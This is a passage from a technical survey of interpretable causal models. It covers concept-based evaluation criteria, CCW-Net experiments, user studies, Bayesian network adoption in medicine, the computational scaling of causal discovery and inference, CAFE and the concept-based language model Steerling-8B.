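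Once a diagram has an interpretation, readers can use it to reason about the model. They can show that one variable cannot influence another because no path joins them, or replace one process and recompute the rest. Tull and colleagues also describe *rewrite explanations*, which work like short proofs. If a model treats every yellow banana as sweet and everything sweet as tasty, these two facts explain why it calls a yellow banana tasty. The explanation holds only if both facts are true of the model, so someone has to check them in the trained model or build them into it.

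Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set stricter conditions. They imagine a reader who has a fixed vocabulary, can judge how well each word applies to a case, and has limited time. A model is interpretable for this reader if it meets three conditions:

- *Shared meaning*: if the reader judges that a change makes an object rounder, the model's score for "round" also rises.
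- *No other influences*: a change that affects none of the shared concepts, such as turning a picture of an apple upside down, does not affect the output.
- *Manageable combinations*: the model combines concepts in a way that the reader can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, however clear each condition is.

The last condition can take the form of an equation. For a reader who can handle only straight-line relationships, the output f must satisfy

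f(c) = ½ × [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every step δ. The function f(c) = 2c passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the right-hand side comes to c² + δ².

Tull and colleagues allow an interpretation to cover only some parts of a model, and they value diagrams with many meaningful parts. Barbiero and colleagues do not require a diagram, since a linear formula over well-named concepts can meet their conditions. Their account is more useful to an evaluator, who can measure whether a model meets each condition. Neither account requires the graph to be true, so the model that predicts smoking from lung cancer, and heart attacks from smoking, could satisfy both.

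The formal conditions also miss some leakage. The test for shared meaning covers only pairs in which the reader ranks one case above the other, so a model can pass it while giving different scores to two garments that the reader considers equally "tops". Barbiero and colleagues say the flat concept bottleneck meets the second and third conditions by design, yet that model leaked heavily on the clothing data. An evaluator should also check that the model gives equal scores to cases that readers score equally.

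### Do the variables mean what their names say?

Evaluators usually compare a model's concept predictions with human labels, but a model can match the labels without detecting the feature that a concept is named after. In a standard dataset of bird photographs, all photographs of a species share the same attribute labels. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict "yellow belly" without using the part of the image that shows the belly. An evaluator could detect this by checking whether the model still predicts "yellow belly" when a branch hides the belly.

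Barbiero and colleagues used a more direct test. They made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit, so they knew the correct order. They tested three models that relate images to text, of the kind researchers use to label concepts automatically. They measured how closely CLIP matched each image to the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 two images side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

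The rankings differed between the models and were often wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes gave a different answer when the same two images were swapped, so their answers did not form a consistent order. De Felice and colleagues used a vision-language model to label chest X-rays, where a similar error would be much harder to notice than with coloured digits.

Barbiero and colleagues then repaired the ranking without retraining. They made a set of example images ordered by redness, matched each test image to the nearest example inside Moondream2's image encoder, and ranked the test images by their matches. The new order was perfect, which suggests that the encoder had captured the colour and that the error arose when the model turned it into an answer. This repair needs someone who can order the examples, which is easy for redness but would require specialists for signs of a collapsed lung.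 The experiment covered only one colour, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

If the redder apples in a test set are also rounder, a model that measures roundness will pass a test for redness. The test cases should therefore differ in the property being tested and in as little else as possible.

### Does the output respond as the graph predicts?

A causal graph's strongest predictions come from its missing arrows. If no path leads from A to D, setting A to any value must leave the distribution of D unchanged. In the hospital's model, for example, changing the treatment must not change severity. If a path does exist, the evaluator can compare the size of the change in D with what the model's equations imply.

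Information that bypasses the named variables also counts as a failure. Barbiero and colleagues measure it by comparing the small changes in the input that affect the output with those that affect the concepts. Suppose the input consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the only concept is z₁. If the output is 3z₁ + z₂, the share of its sensitivity that lies outside the concept is

1 − 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.1

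For the output z₁ + z₂, the share is 0.5. A score of zero means that, for small changes around the given case, the output depends only on the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues applied this measure to step-by-step reasoning written by the language model Qwen2.5. The score was above 0.8, so the written reasoning accounted for little of what determined the next word.

Setting variables one at a time can miss a variable's effect if another variable can produce the same result. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two sensors detects smoke, and both do. Disconnecting one sensor changes nothing, although each is enough to set off the alarm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and describes it as common in neural networks. An evaluator who finds no effect should therefore also try setting several variables together.

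### CCW-Net and each concept's share of the effect

CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network) trains concepts to drive the output and then measures how much they do. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) attach it to a finished model without changing that model. An encoder turns the model's last internal layer into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can record how the concept appears in the particular case. A final stage computes the output from these vectors alone, and a vector of zeros contributes nothing.

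Let M stand for the concept vectors of a given case, h(M) for the resulting output, and h(0) for the output when every vector is zero. Let dⱼ be the change from h(0) when only concept j has its usual vector. Training rewards correct outputs, correct concepts and three further properties:

- *Necessity*: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one typical of cases where it is present leaves the output unchanged.
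- *Sufficiency*: h(0) plus the dⱼ of every concept that is present equals the expert's output.
- *Independence*: h(M) − h(0) equals the sum of dⱼ over all concepts.

For example, suppose an aircraft's pitch command is 0.1 with all concepts at zero, "lead pursuit" adds 0.3, and "dive" subtracts 0.6. If only these two concepts are present, sufficiency requires the expert's command to be −0.2. A fourth, optional term requires each concept that is present to contribute at least an equal share of the effect.

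The name "necessity" is a little misleading. A cause is usually called necessary if the effect would not have happened without it. The rule instead discourages the model from responding when someone switches on an absent concept. A pilot who sets "climb" to "present" by hand, to see what the model would do, may see little change. None of the results below measures the effect of switching on an absent concept alone, so an evaluator would need to test that separately.

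Rountree and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- In a flight simulator, a plane follows another plane. The concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit (aiming ahead of or behind the other plane), climb and dive, and two of them are present at any time.
- In a racing game, a car drives around a track. The concepts are straight, left and right, and one is present at a time.
- In the bird photographs, the model identifies one of 200 species from 112 attributes, of which about seven are present in each image.

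The table gives the percentage of the measured effect that passes through the concepts that are present, with 95 per cent intervals over ten training runs. The "unaligned" version has the same architecture but is trained without the terms for necessity, sufficiency, independence and equal shares. The older design is CW-Net (by Kenny and colleagues) for the aircraft and the car, and a flat concept bottleneck for the birds. The last column gives the percentage that would result if every concept had an equal effect.

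| Task | CCW-Net, aligned | CCW-Net, unaligned | Older design | Equal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 | 50 |
| Driving | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 | 33 |
| Birds | Not trained | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 41.6 ± 0.6 | About 6 |

Most of the improvement over the older designs comes from the architecture. The additional training terms raised the share by 6.4 points for the aircraft and 2.3 for the car, with overlapping intervals in both cases. If the runs are independent, the aircraft difference is about three times its standard error and so probably real, but the car difference is no larger than its standard error.

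The older designs predicted concepts well, but their outputs did not depend mainly on the concepts that were present. CW-Net was 91 and 98 per cent accurate on the two pairs of aircraft concepts, yet the concepts that were present accounted for only half of the effect on its output. The flat bottleneck was 97.7 per cent accurate on bird attributes, but absent attributes accounted for more than half of the effect. The few attributes that were present still accounted for about seven times as much of the effect as they would if all attributes contributed equally.

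### What the percentages leave out

The percentages do not measure the same thing in all three tasks. For the aircraft, Rountree and colleagues match similar cases that differ in one respect, such as climbing instead of diving. They swap the concept vectors of the matched cases one group at a time and record how the output changes. The figures for "lead" and "lag" come from comparisons in which only "climb" and "dive" change. They show whether the side effects of that change pass through the pursuit concept that is present or the one that is absent. A high figure means that little of the effect passes through the absent concept, as it should. But if the output changes because the vector for "lead" has changed while its label has not, that vector must carry information that the label does not. The aircraft result therefore does not mean that the four labels explain 94.5 per cent of the flying.

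For the car, the figure for the concept that is present comes from swapping that concept for another. For the birds, Rountree and colleagues set one attribute at a time to "absent" and compare the resulting changes.

In the driving task, CCW-Net also controlled the car less accurately than CW-Net. Its error in reproducing the original driver's commands was 0.0419, 28 times that of CW-Net, although both cars completed the task. This version represented each concept with a single number. Using 16 numbers per concept reduced the error to 0.0031, but the share carried by the concept that was present fell to 71.9 per cent.

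A stricter test in the paper's appendix added a placebo concept, which should have no bearing on the task. In the aircraft model, the placebo accounted for 98.2 per cent of the effect without the additional training terms and 28.2 per cent with them. This is the clearest evidence that the terms help, but also that they fall well short of guaranteeing that the right concepts drive the output. In the driving task, the placebo accounted for 34.6 per cent.

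Wrong labels caused a similar problem. In a version with a larger encoder, mislabelling 10 per cent of the training concepts reduced the aircraft share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed this change, because concept accuracy fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent on one pair of concepts and stayed about the same on the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a related control: running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier used an untrained language model's activations on 300 film reviews to predict, better than chance, whether each review was positive. Predicting a concept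 from a network's activations therefore does not show that the network learned the concept, let alone that it uses it.

With 20 random networks for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the control need not take much computation. It would also help interpret some earlier results. For example, an untrained version of Dominici and colleagues' concept graph model would pass their blocking test too, because the model's structure guarantees the result.

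Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to causes within the model. A perfect score would show that "dive" controls the pitch command, but not that diving was the right thing to do or that the plane was diving.

### Does the graph agree with experiments in the world?

Tull and colleagues suggest labelling each explanation as being about the model or about the world, so that nobody mistakes an explanation of the model for advice. In their example, an explanation attributes part of a woman's estimated stroke risk to her profession. Even if the estimate is exactly right, she shouldn't change jobs on that basis.

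The statistical checks described earlier can rule out some graphs, but the best test of a model meant to guide action is to forecast the result of an experiment before running it. The hospital's graph predicts that treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.55 to 0.70, while a model that leaves out severity predicts that treatment lowers it by 0.12. A trial with 100 patients in each group would measure the effect with a standard error of about 0.07. The two forecasts differ by 0.27, or about four standard errors, so even this small trial would probably show which was wrong.

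Detecting smaller errors requires much larger trials. For the difference between an effect of 0.15 and one of 0.12 to be twice the standard error, the hospital would need about 2,000 patients in each group. Many models will pass a small trial because it cannot detect their errors.

The evaluator should compare predicted and actual recovery rates in each group, as well as the difference between the groups. The thrombectomy model of Herzog and colleagues predicted a treatment effect within the trial's margin of error, but it also predicted twice the true rate of good outcomes without treatment. A doctor choosing between treatments might accept that error, but a doctor telling a patient her chances would not.

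### Can readers predict the model and decide better?

None of these tests shows whether a person benefits. Barbiero and colleagues argue that evaluators can check their formal conditions by calculation, but a claim such as "people can predict what this model will do with new cases" needs a study with users. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise leaves studies of human understanding outside its statistical framework. It also cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, which suggests that most readers won't be able to follow a graph of 50 variables even if every arrow is right.

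Madumal and colleagues tested causal explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2020). Their 120 participants watched a computer agent play the strategy game StarCraft II, received explanations of its behaviour, and then predicted what it would do. The causal explanations answered questions such as "Why did you do that?" by following a chain from an action to the agent's goals. Participants who saw them made better predictions than those who got other kinds of explanation. However, the agent had learned to play without the causal model that described it, so the study is better evidence for explaining behaviour through causes than for building a causal graph into the predictor.

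Models that do poorly on the internal tests may still give people good explanations. Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Human Mental Models of Self-Driving Cars*, put CW-Net in a real car and found that its explanations helped the person behind the wheel anticipate what the car would do. In Rountree and colleagues' tests, the concepts that CW-Net marked as present accounted for no more than an equal share of the effect. The tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that an explanation can help people predict a system without describing how it works.

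Seeing how a model works can help people predict its output without helping them make better decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. When the formula was short, people who saw it could predict the model's output better. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models had no causal graph, which would give people even more to look at.

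Causal diagrams can also make people's decisions worse. In *How Causal Information Affects Decisions*, Zheng and colleagues (2020) asked people to make choices about everyday matters such as body weight and type 2 diabetes, with or without causal information. Earlier research had mostly used invented situations, where people can reason well from a causal diagram because they have no prior beliefs. In familiar situations, the added information made choices less accurate. It helped people with no experience of the subject, but people who already had beliefs about it made worse choices. The information described the world rather than a model's workings, so the result is especially relevant to a bank or hospital that offers its causal graph as advice.

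A study of a built-in causal model should record what participants already know and report results separately for novices and experienced people. It should also include cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a participant who always agrees with it will also be right 90 per cent of the time, without understanding anything. As a placebo, some participants could see the model's causal diagram with its arrows shuffled. If they were as satisfied and decided as well as those who saw the original diagram, the original arrows would have contributed nothing.

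### Why few clinicians use Bayesian networks

Medicine's decades of experience with Bayesian networks have been discouraging. *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare: What Is Preventing Their Adoption?* (Kyrimi et al., 2021) reviewed the published work and found little evidence that doctors use the networks in practice. The paper attributes this to a gap between developing an accurate network and showing that it is clinically useful.

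A network can pass the other tests by having well-named variables, responding correctly to changes and agreeing with experiments, yet still leave doctors' decisions unchanged. To show that it is useful, a hospital would have to compare the decisions of doctors who have the network with those of doctors who don't, and preferably their patients' outcomes too. Neither an accuracy score on old records nor a doctor's opinion that the graph looks sensible can show whether the network helps.

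Low adoption is only weak evidence against readable graphs, because a hospital may reject a model for unrelated reasons, such as the time it takes to enter the data. But it does show that a readable structure has not been enough to persuade doctors. Zheng and colleagues' results also raise the most doubt about readers like doctors, who bring strong beliefs to any medical diagram. Those beliefs are better founded than a layperson's, however, and a doctor may use the diagram to find errors in the model rather than be confused by it. A hospital can find out which happens by testing the diagram with its own staff before relying on it.

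## How far these models scale

A person can take in the hospital's three-variable graph at a glance, and a computer can list every alternative to it. A full medical record may contain hundreds of variables, which means storing larger mechanisms, searching more graphs and doing longer calculations. A model that is manageable in one of these respects can be infeasible in another.

### The size of a probability table

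A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, one for each combination of the causes' values. That is 8 for 3 causes, 1,024 for 10 and about a million for 20. The number doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the graph, so 1,000 variables that each have three causes need only 8,000 probabilities in total.

The amount of data usually limits the size of these models before memory does. A computer can easily store 1,024 probabilities, but the hospital's 1,000 records would provide an average of only about one patient to estimate each one.

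A formula needs fewer numbers than a table that lists a probability for every combination of causes. In a *noisy-OR*, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect. If two infections cause fever with chances of 0.6 and 0.5, and nothing else does, a patient with both has a fever with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With 20 causes, the formula needs 21 numbers, one per cause and one for causes outside the model, while the table needs about a million. However, the formula can't represent interactions, such as two drugs that work only when a patient takes both.

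### The number of possible graphs

There are 25 possible causal graphs on 3 variables, 29,281 on 5 and about 4.2 × 10^18 on 10. A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years for the ten-variable case. Exact search methods avoid checking every graph by building the best one from the best choices for smaller sets of variables. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, but 30 have about a billion, so for larger problems researchers mostly use shortcuts such as the greedy search in GES.

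David Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek proved in 2004 that finding the best-scoring graph is *NP-hard*. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast on every case as the cases grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even with unlimited data, instant answers to every independence question and a small limit on the number of causes per variable.

The proof relies on distributions that no graph over the measured variables describes exactly. The number of tests that PC needs grows as a power of the number of variables if the true graph has no hidden common causes, the data satisfy faithfulness, and each variable has only a few neighbours. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is fast for every distribution, but it doesn't show that the hospital's graph is hard to find.

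Recent methods can process hundreds of variables. *No More Maybe-Arrows* (2026) reports that its method, CausalSAGE, took 59 seconds for a network of 56 variables, about 3 minutes for 223 and about 12 minutes for 724, on a single ordinary processor. These times do not include running FCI and RFCI, two older search algorithms that allow for hidden common causes.

More flexible assumptions make the search slower. In *Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data via Truncated Basis Function Scores* (2025), a version of PC with two general-purpose tests for nonlinear dependence could not finish within the time limit on 20 variables. The paper's own score and test, which approximate each curve with a few simple functions, ran on 100 variables.

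A fast method can still produce an inaccurate graph, and researchers often test accuracy on smaller graphs than they use to test speed. *PACER* (2026) measures running time on up to 300 variables but accuracy on no more than 50. Large simulations can also contain the variance clue that once made NOTEARS look more accurate than it was. *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026) therefore gives every variable the same variance before it compares methods on increasingly large graphs.

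Biologists would like to use these models on many more variables. *Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (2026) notes that problems in fields such as genomics now have tens of thousands of variables. With 20,000 genes there are about 200 million pairs, so even a method that classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly would make about 200,000 mistakes.

### Treewidth and the cost of an answer

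To answer a question from its graph and probability tables, the model adds up probabilities over all the variables that the question leaves out. Fifty yes-or-no variables have about 10^15 combinations of values. Standard methods avoid listing every combination by summing out one variable at a time, and the computation required depends on how interconnected the graph is.

*Treewidth* measures this entanglement. The procedure for finding it drops the arrowheads, links any two variables that share an effect, and then removes the variables one by one. Before removing each variable, it counts the variable's remaining neighbours and links them to each other. The highest count is the width of that order of removal, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves.

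In the shop's graph, advertising and weather both affect visitors, so we link them to each other as well as to visitors. Visitors is also linked to sales. If we remove sales, advertising, weather and visitors in that order, they have 1, 2, 1 and 0 remaining neighbors when removed, so the largest count is 2. Starting with visitors would give a largest count of 3. No order gives a largest count below 2, so the treewidth is 2.

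Removing a yes-or-no variable with w neighbours requires a table with 2^(w+1) entries. The shop needs 8 entries, but a graph of treewidth 30 needs about two billion, and each further unit of treewidth doubles the number. If the treewidth stays the same, the total computation grows in proportion to the number of variables, so a chain of 1,000 variables is easy to handle.

A graph can have few arrows and still have a high treewidth. Suppose 900 variables form a 30-by-30 grid, with arrows from each to its neighbours on the right and below. No variable has more than two causes, so the tables hold at most 3,600 probabilities. But the treewidth is at least 30, because the paths keep splitting and rejoining.

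Interventions never raise the treewidth, because they only delete arrows, but counterfactuals can. The usual way to compute a counterfactual is to join two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, through the background terms they share. Adnan Darwiche and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the original model has treewidth w, the joined graph has treewidth at most 2w + 1. If w is 10 and every variable and background term has two values, the largest table could grow from 2,048 entries to about four million.

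### What the hardness of inference implies

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Some nodes set the puzzle's variables to true or false at random, others record whether each condition is met, and a final node is "yes" only if all the conditions hold. The probability of "yes" is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an inference method that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

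Few medical networks resemble a hard logic puzzle, and Cooper's theorem doesn't apply to networks of low treewidth. Simulation can also give approximate answers. To forecast the result of treating everyone, a program can set treatment to 1 and simulate 10,000 patients by following the arrows from cause to effect. The estimated recovery rate will usually be within 0.01 of the model's exact answer, whatever the treewidth.

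Simulation is less useful for questions about a patient with a rare combination of symptoms. If one patient in a million has that combination, 10,000 simulated patients will probably include nobody like her. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer to such questions is NP-hard in general. A large model may therefore forecast a policy's effects within seconds, while a diagnosis or the abduction step of a counterfactual may be hard to compute.

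### Fewer arrows, grouped variables and circuits

Leaving out weak arrows is the simplest way to reduce all these requirements, but someone who does this to save computing time has no evidence that the direct effects they represent are absent.

Another option is to group variables. Putting 100 measurements into 10 groups reduces the number of pairs from 4,950 to 45. Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains when a grouped model can still answer causal questions correctly, and uses neural networks to learn the grouping and the mechanisms. The main condition is that detailed values mapped to the same grouped value must have the same effects.

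Total cholesterol shows how this condition can fail. LDL cholesterol of 130 and HDL of 70 add up to 200, and so do 150 and 50. If LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect on that risk. A reader who sees only the grouped variable would not know this.

A *probabilistic circuit* is a network of sums and products that computes probabilities. If its structure meets certain conditions, it can answer many questions in one pass, in time proportional to its size. For the share of the hospital's patients who get the treatment and recover, the circuit computes

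0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.29

Replacing the doctors' treatment rates of 0.8 and 0.2 with 1 gives the recovery rate if everyone were treated, which is 0.70.

Replacing the doctors' treatment rate computes an intervention because this circuit comes from the causal graph. Darwiche showed in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (2022) that such a circuit can sometimes stay small even when the treewidth is large, because an SCM's mechanisms are deterministic functions. In the worst case it still grows exponentially. Developers can also learn a circuit of manageable size directly from data, but its sums and products need not correspond to causes, so it may contain no number for the treatment rate that could be replaced to compute the intervention.

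### CAFE and prediction without a graph

A pretrained network can do most of the computing in advance. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, train one to answer counterfactual questions about tables it has never seen. Each training task has three steps:

1. The program draws a random graph with 3 to 64 variables, along with random mechanisms and noise.
2. It simulates 2,000 cases twice, once as they happened and once with one variable set to a new value. Both versions of a case have the same noise.
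3. The network receives the ordinary records of about half the cases, the record of one other case and the new value. It learns to predict that case's outcome in the second simulation, by giving a probability to each of 5,000 ranges.

Once trained, CAFE processes a new table in a single pass. This took 0.12 seconds for a table with 1,000 rows and 53 variables, while DiBS, which estimates graphs and mechanisms from scratch for each table, took more than 13 hours. CAFE's time excludes training, which its developers need to do only once.

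The theory behind CAFE assumes independent additive noise and no unmeasured variables. Under these conditions, the graph and the exact distribution of the data determine each counterfactual, as long as the change does not produce combinations of causes that never occur in the data. If several graphs fit the data, CAFE aims to weight each graph's answer by that graph's probability.

Han and colleagues tested this on three Gaussian variables, T, X and Y, each with variance 1 and every pair with a correlation of 0.5. Six graphs fit equally well. If T had been 1 higher in a particular case, Y would be unchanged under three of the graphs, 1/2 higher under two and 1/3 higher under one. Every order of the variables is equally likely in the simulated training systems, so the correct weights for these three outcomes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With 1,000 rows, CAFE's average prediction had a typical error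 of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for DiBS and 0.24 for another method, DECI.

More rows can bring CAFE closer to these weights but cannot show which graph is true. Users should also look at the whole distribution, because its average, a rise of 0.22, is not the answer under any of the six graphs.

When the data determined a single answer, CAFE had the lowest error on six of seven simulated datasets. But its errors on two of those six were large, at 0.93 and 1.20. Assuming the intervention changed nothing would have given errors of 1.36 and 1.37.

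Han and colleagues also tested CAFE on a simulated production line for hydraulic valves, which has 104 hidden variables and so breaks the assumptions. CAFE had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it together with a different force. With 53 measured variables, it was right 98 per cent of the time at one force, compared with 94 per cent for assuming no change. At a higher force it was right every time, but so was DiBS, which suggests that this question was easy. Hidden variables evidently don't always ruin the predictions. But CAFE was trained on systems without hidden common causes, so its weights don't account for them, and a hospital that had not recorded severity would get no warning.

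CAFE predicts counterfactuals but does not produce a causal graph that a reader could inspect. A doctor who knows that severity comes before treatment has no arrow to correct, and nobody can trace which causes led to the answer. Han and colleagues mention another pretrained model, by Reuter and colleagues, that accepts a full or partial graph as input. This gives experts some influence, but the model answers questions about interventions, not about what would have happened in a single case.

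### Labels, experts and readers

Faster computers don't reduce the work of naming variables. Labelling 10,000 bird photographs for 112 attributes takes 1.12 million judgements, or more than 900 hours at three seconds each.

Language models can do this faster. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) used them to label 11 billion short passages of text. One language model wrote about 500 million free-form tags for a sample of 44 million passages, and the researchers' software grouped the tags into about 33,600 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts, and a few labels for features such as tone, to all 11 billion passages.

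People checked only a small part of the result. Nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They recognised a clear concept in 55 per cent of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of words, but 34 concepts are about 0.1 per cent of the library. A fitting name also doesn't show that the label is right for a particular passage.

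Agreeing on arrows takes even more work, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs. At one minute per pair, an expert would need over 80 hours, and two experts who agreed on 95 per cent of the pairs would still have about 250 to discuss. The 724-variable network has 261,726 pairs, which would take one expert more than two working years. Asking a language model is faster, but the models that Kumar and colleagues tested answered yes for 28 per cent of unrelated or loosely related pairs. Covering both directions for 100 variables takes 9,900 separate questions, so at that rate a graph with few true arrows could gain more than 2,700 false ones.

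The finished graph also has to be readable. Suppose a cause leads to an outcome through ten layers of two variables each, with arrows from both variables in one layer to both in the next. The graph has only 22 variables and 40 arrows, but 1,024 paths lead from the cause to the outcome. Software can add up the effects along all these paths at once, but a reader who wants to know why the total is large cannot go through them all.

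Software can show only the part of a causal graph that bears on one question. To check the effect of a treatment on recovery, a doctor needs to see the paths between the two and their common causes, and can ignore much of the rest. But a missing common cause may be hard to spot in this view, because the doctor sees only what the modeller included. Finding out whether the smaller diagram helps would require user tests.

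### A language model with tens of thousands of concepts

Madsen and colleagues labelled the text to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Language models choose each word, or part of a word, by giving every candidate a score. Steerling first expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, so that each score is

score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

The sum includes about 33,700 named concepts and roughly three times as many unnamed ones, which the model forms during training. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each word.

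They call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training ensures that an explanation can predict the effects of interventions on the model. Let Δ̂ be the change in a score that the explanation predicts, and Δ the change that occurs when someone makes the intervention and runs the model again. The two must satisfy

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The variables in the explanation must also be part of the computation, have accurate descriptions and account for a sufficient share of the output. Training must have prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question.

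Suppose the concept "sport" adds 1.6 to the score for the word "goal". Removing the concept at the final step lowers the score by exactly 1.6, as the explanation predicts, because that step is a simple sum. The guarantee covers the score for one word, not how the rest of the text will change.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a score. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output a reader could explain in words. After they trained the model to follow instructions, the figure rose to 89 per cent, but the named and unnamed concepts also overlapped more.

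The main training run used 320 GPUs for 21 days, or about 161,000 GPU-hours, on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A shorter run on another 150 billion tokens followed. The added concept components make up 4 per cent of the model's parameters, compared with about 89 per cent in a version with 10 million parameters.

| Model | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
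| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training, so the table can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. An opaque model of the same size, trained on the same data, would be a better comparison. Madsen and colleagues made such comparisons with much smaller models and concluded that the reduction does not grow with scale, and that their measures of interpretability improve with scale. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, while five other models averaged about 45 per cent.

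Steerling shows that built-in concepts can work at a far larger scale than any causal graph in this field, but it has no causal graph of the world. Descriptions of its design use the word "causal" partly because each block of text can draw only on itself and earlier blocks, and partly because concepts affect the model's own scores. It has no arrow from "smoking" to "lung cancer", so removing "smoking" at the final step doesn't change the contribution of "lung cancer". A reader can use the explanation to predict exactly how the score for "tumour" will change, even if what the model has learned about tumours is wrong.
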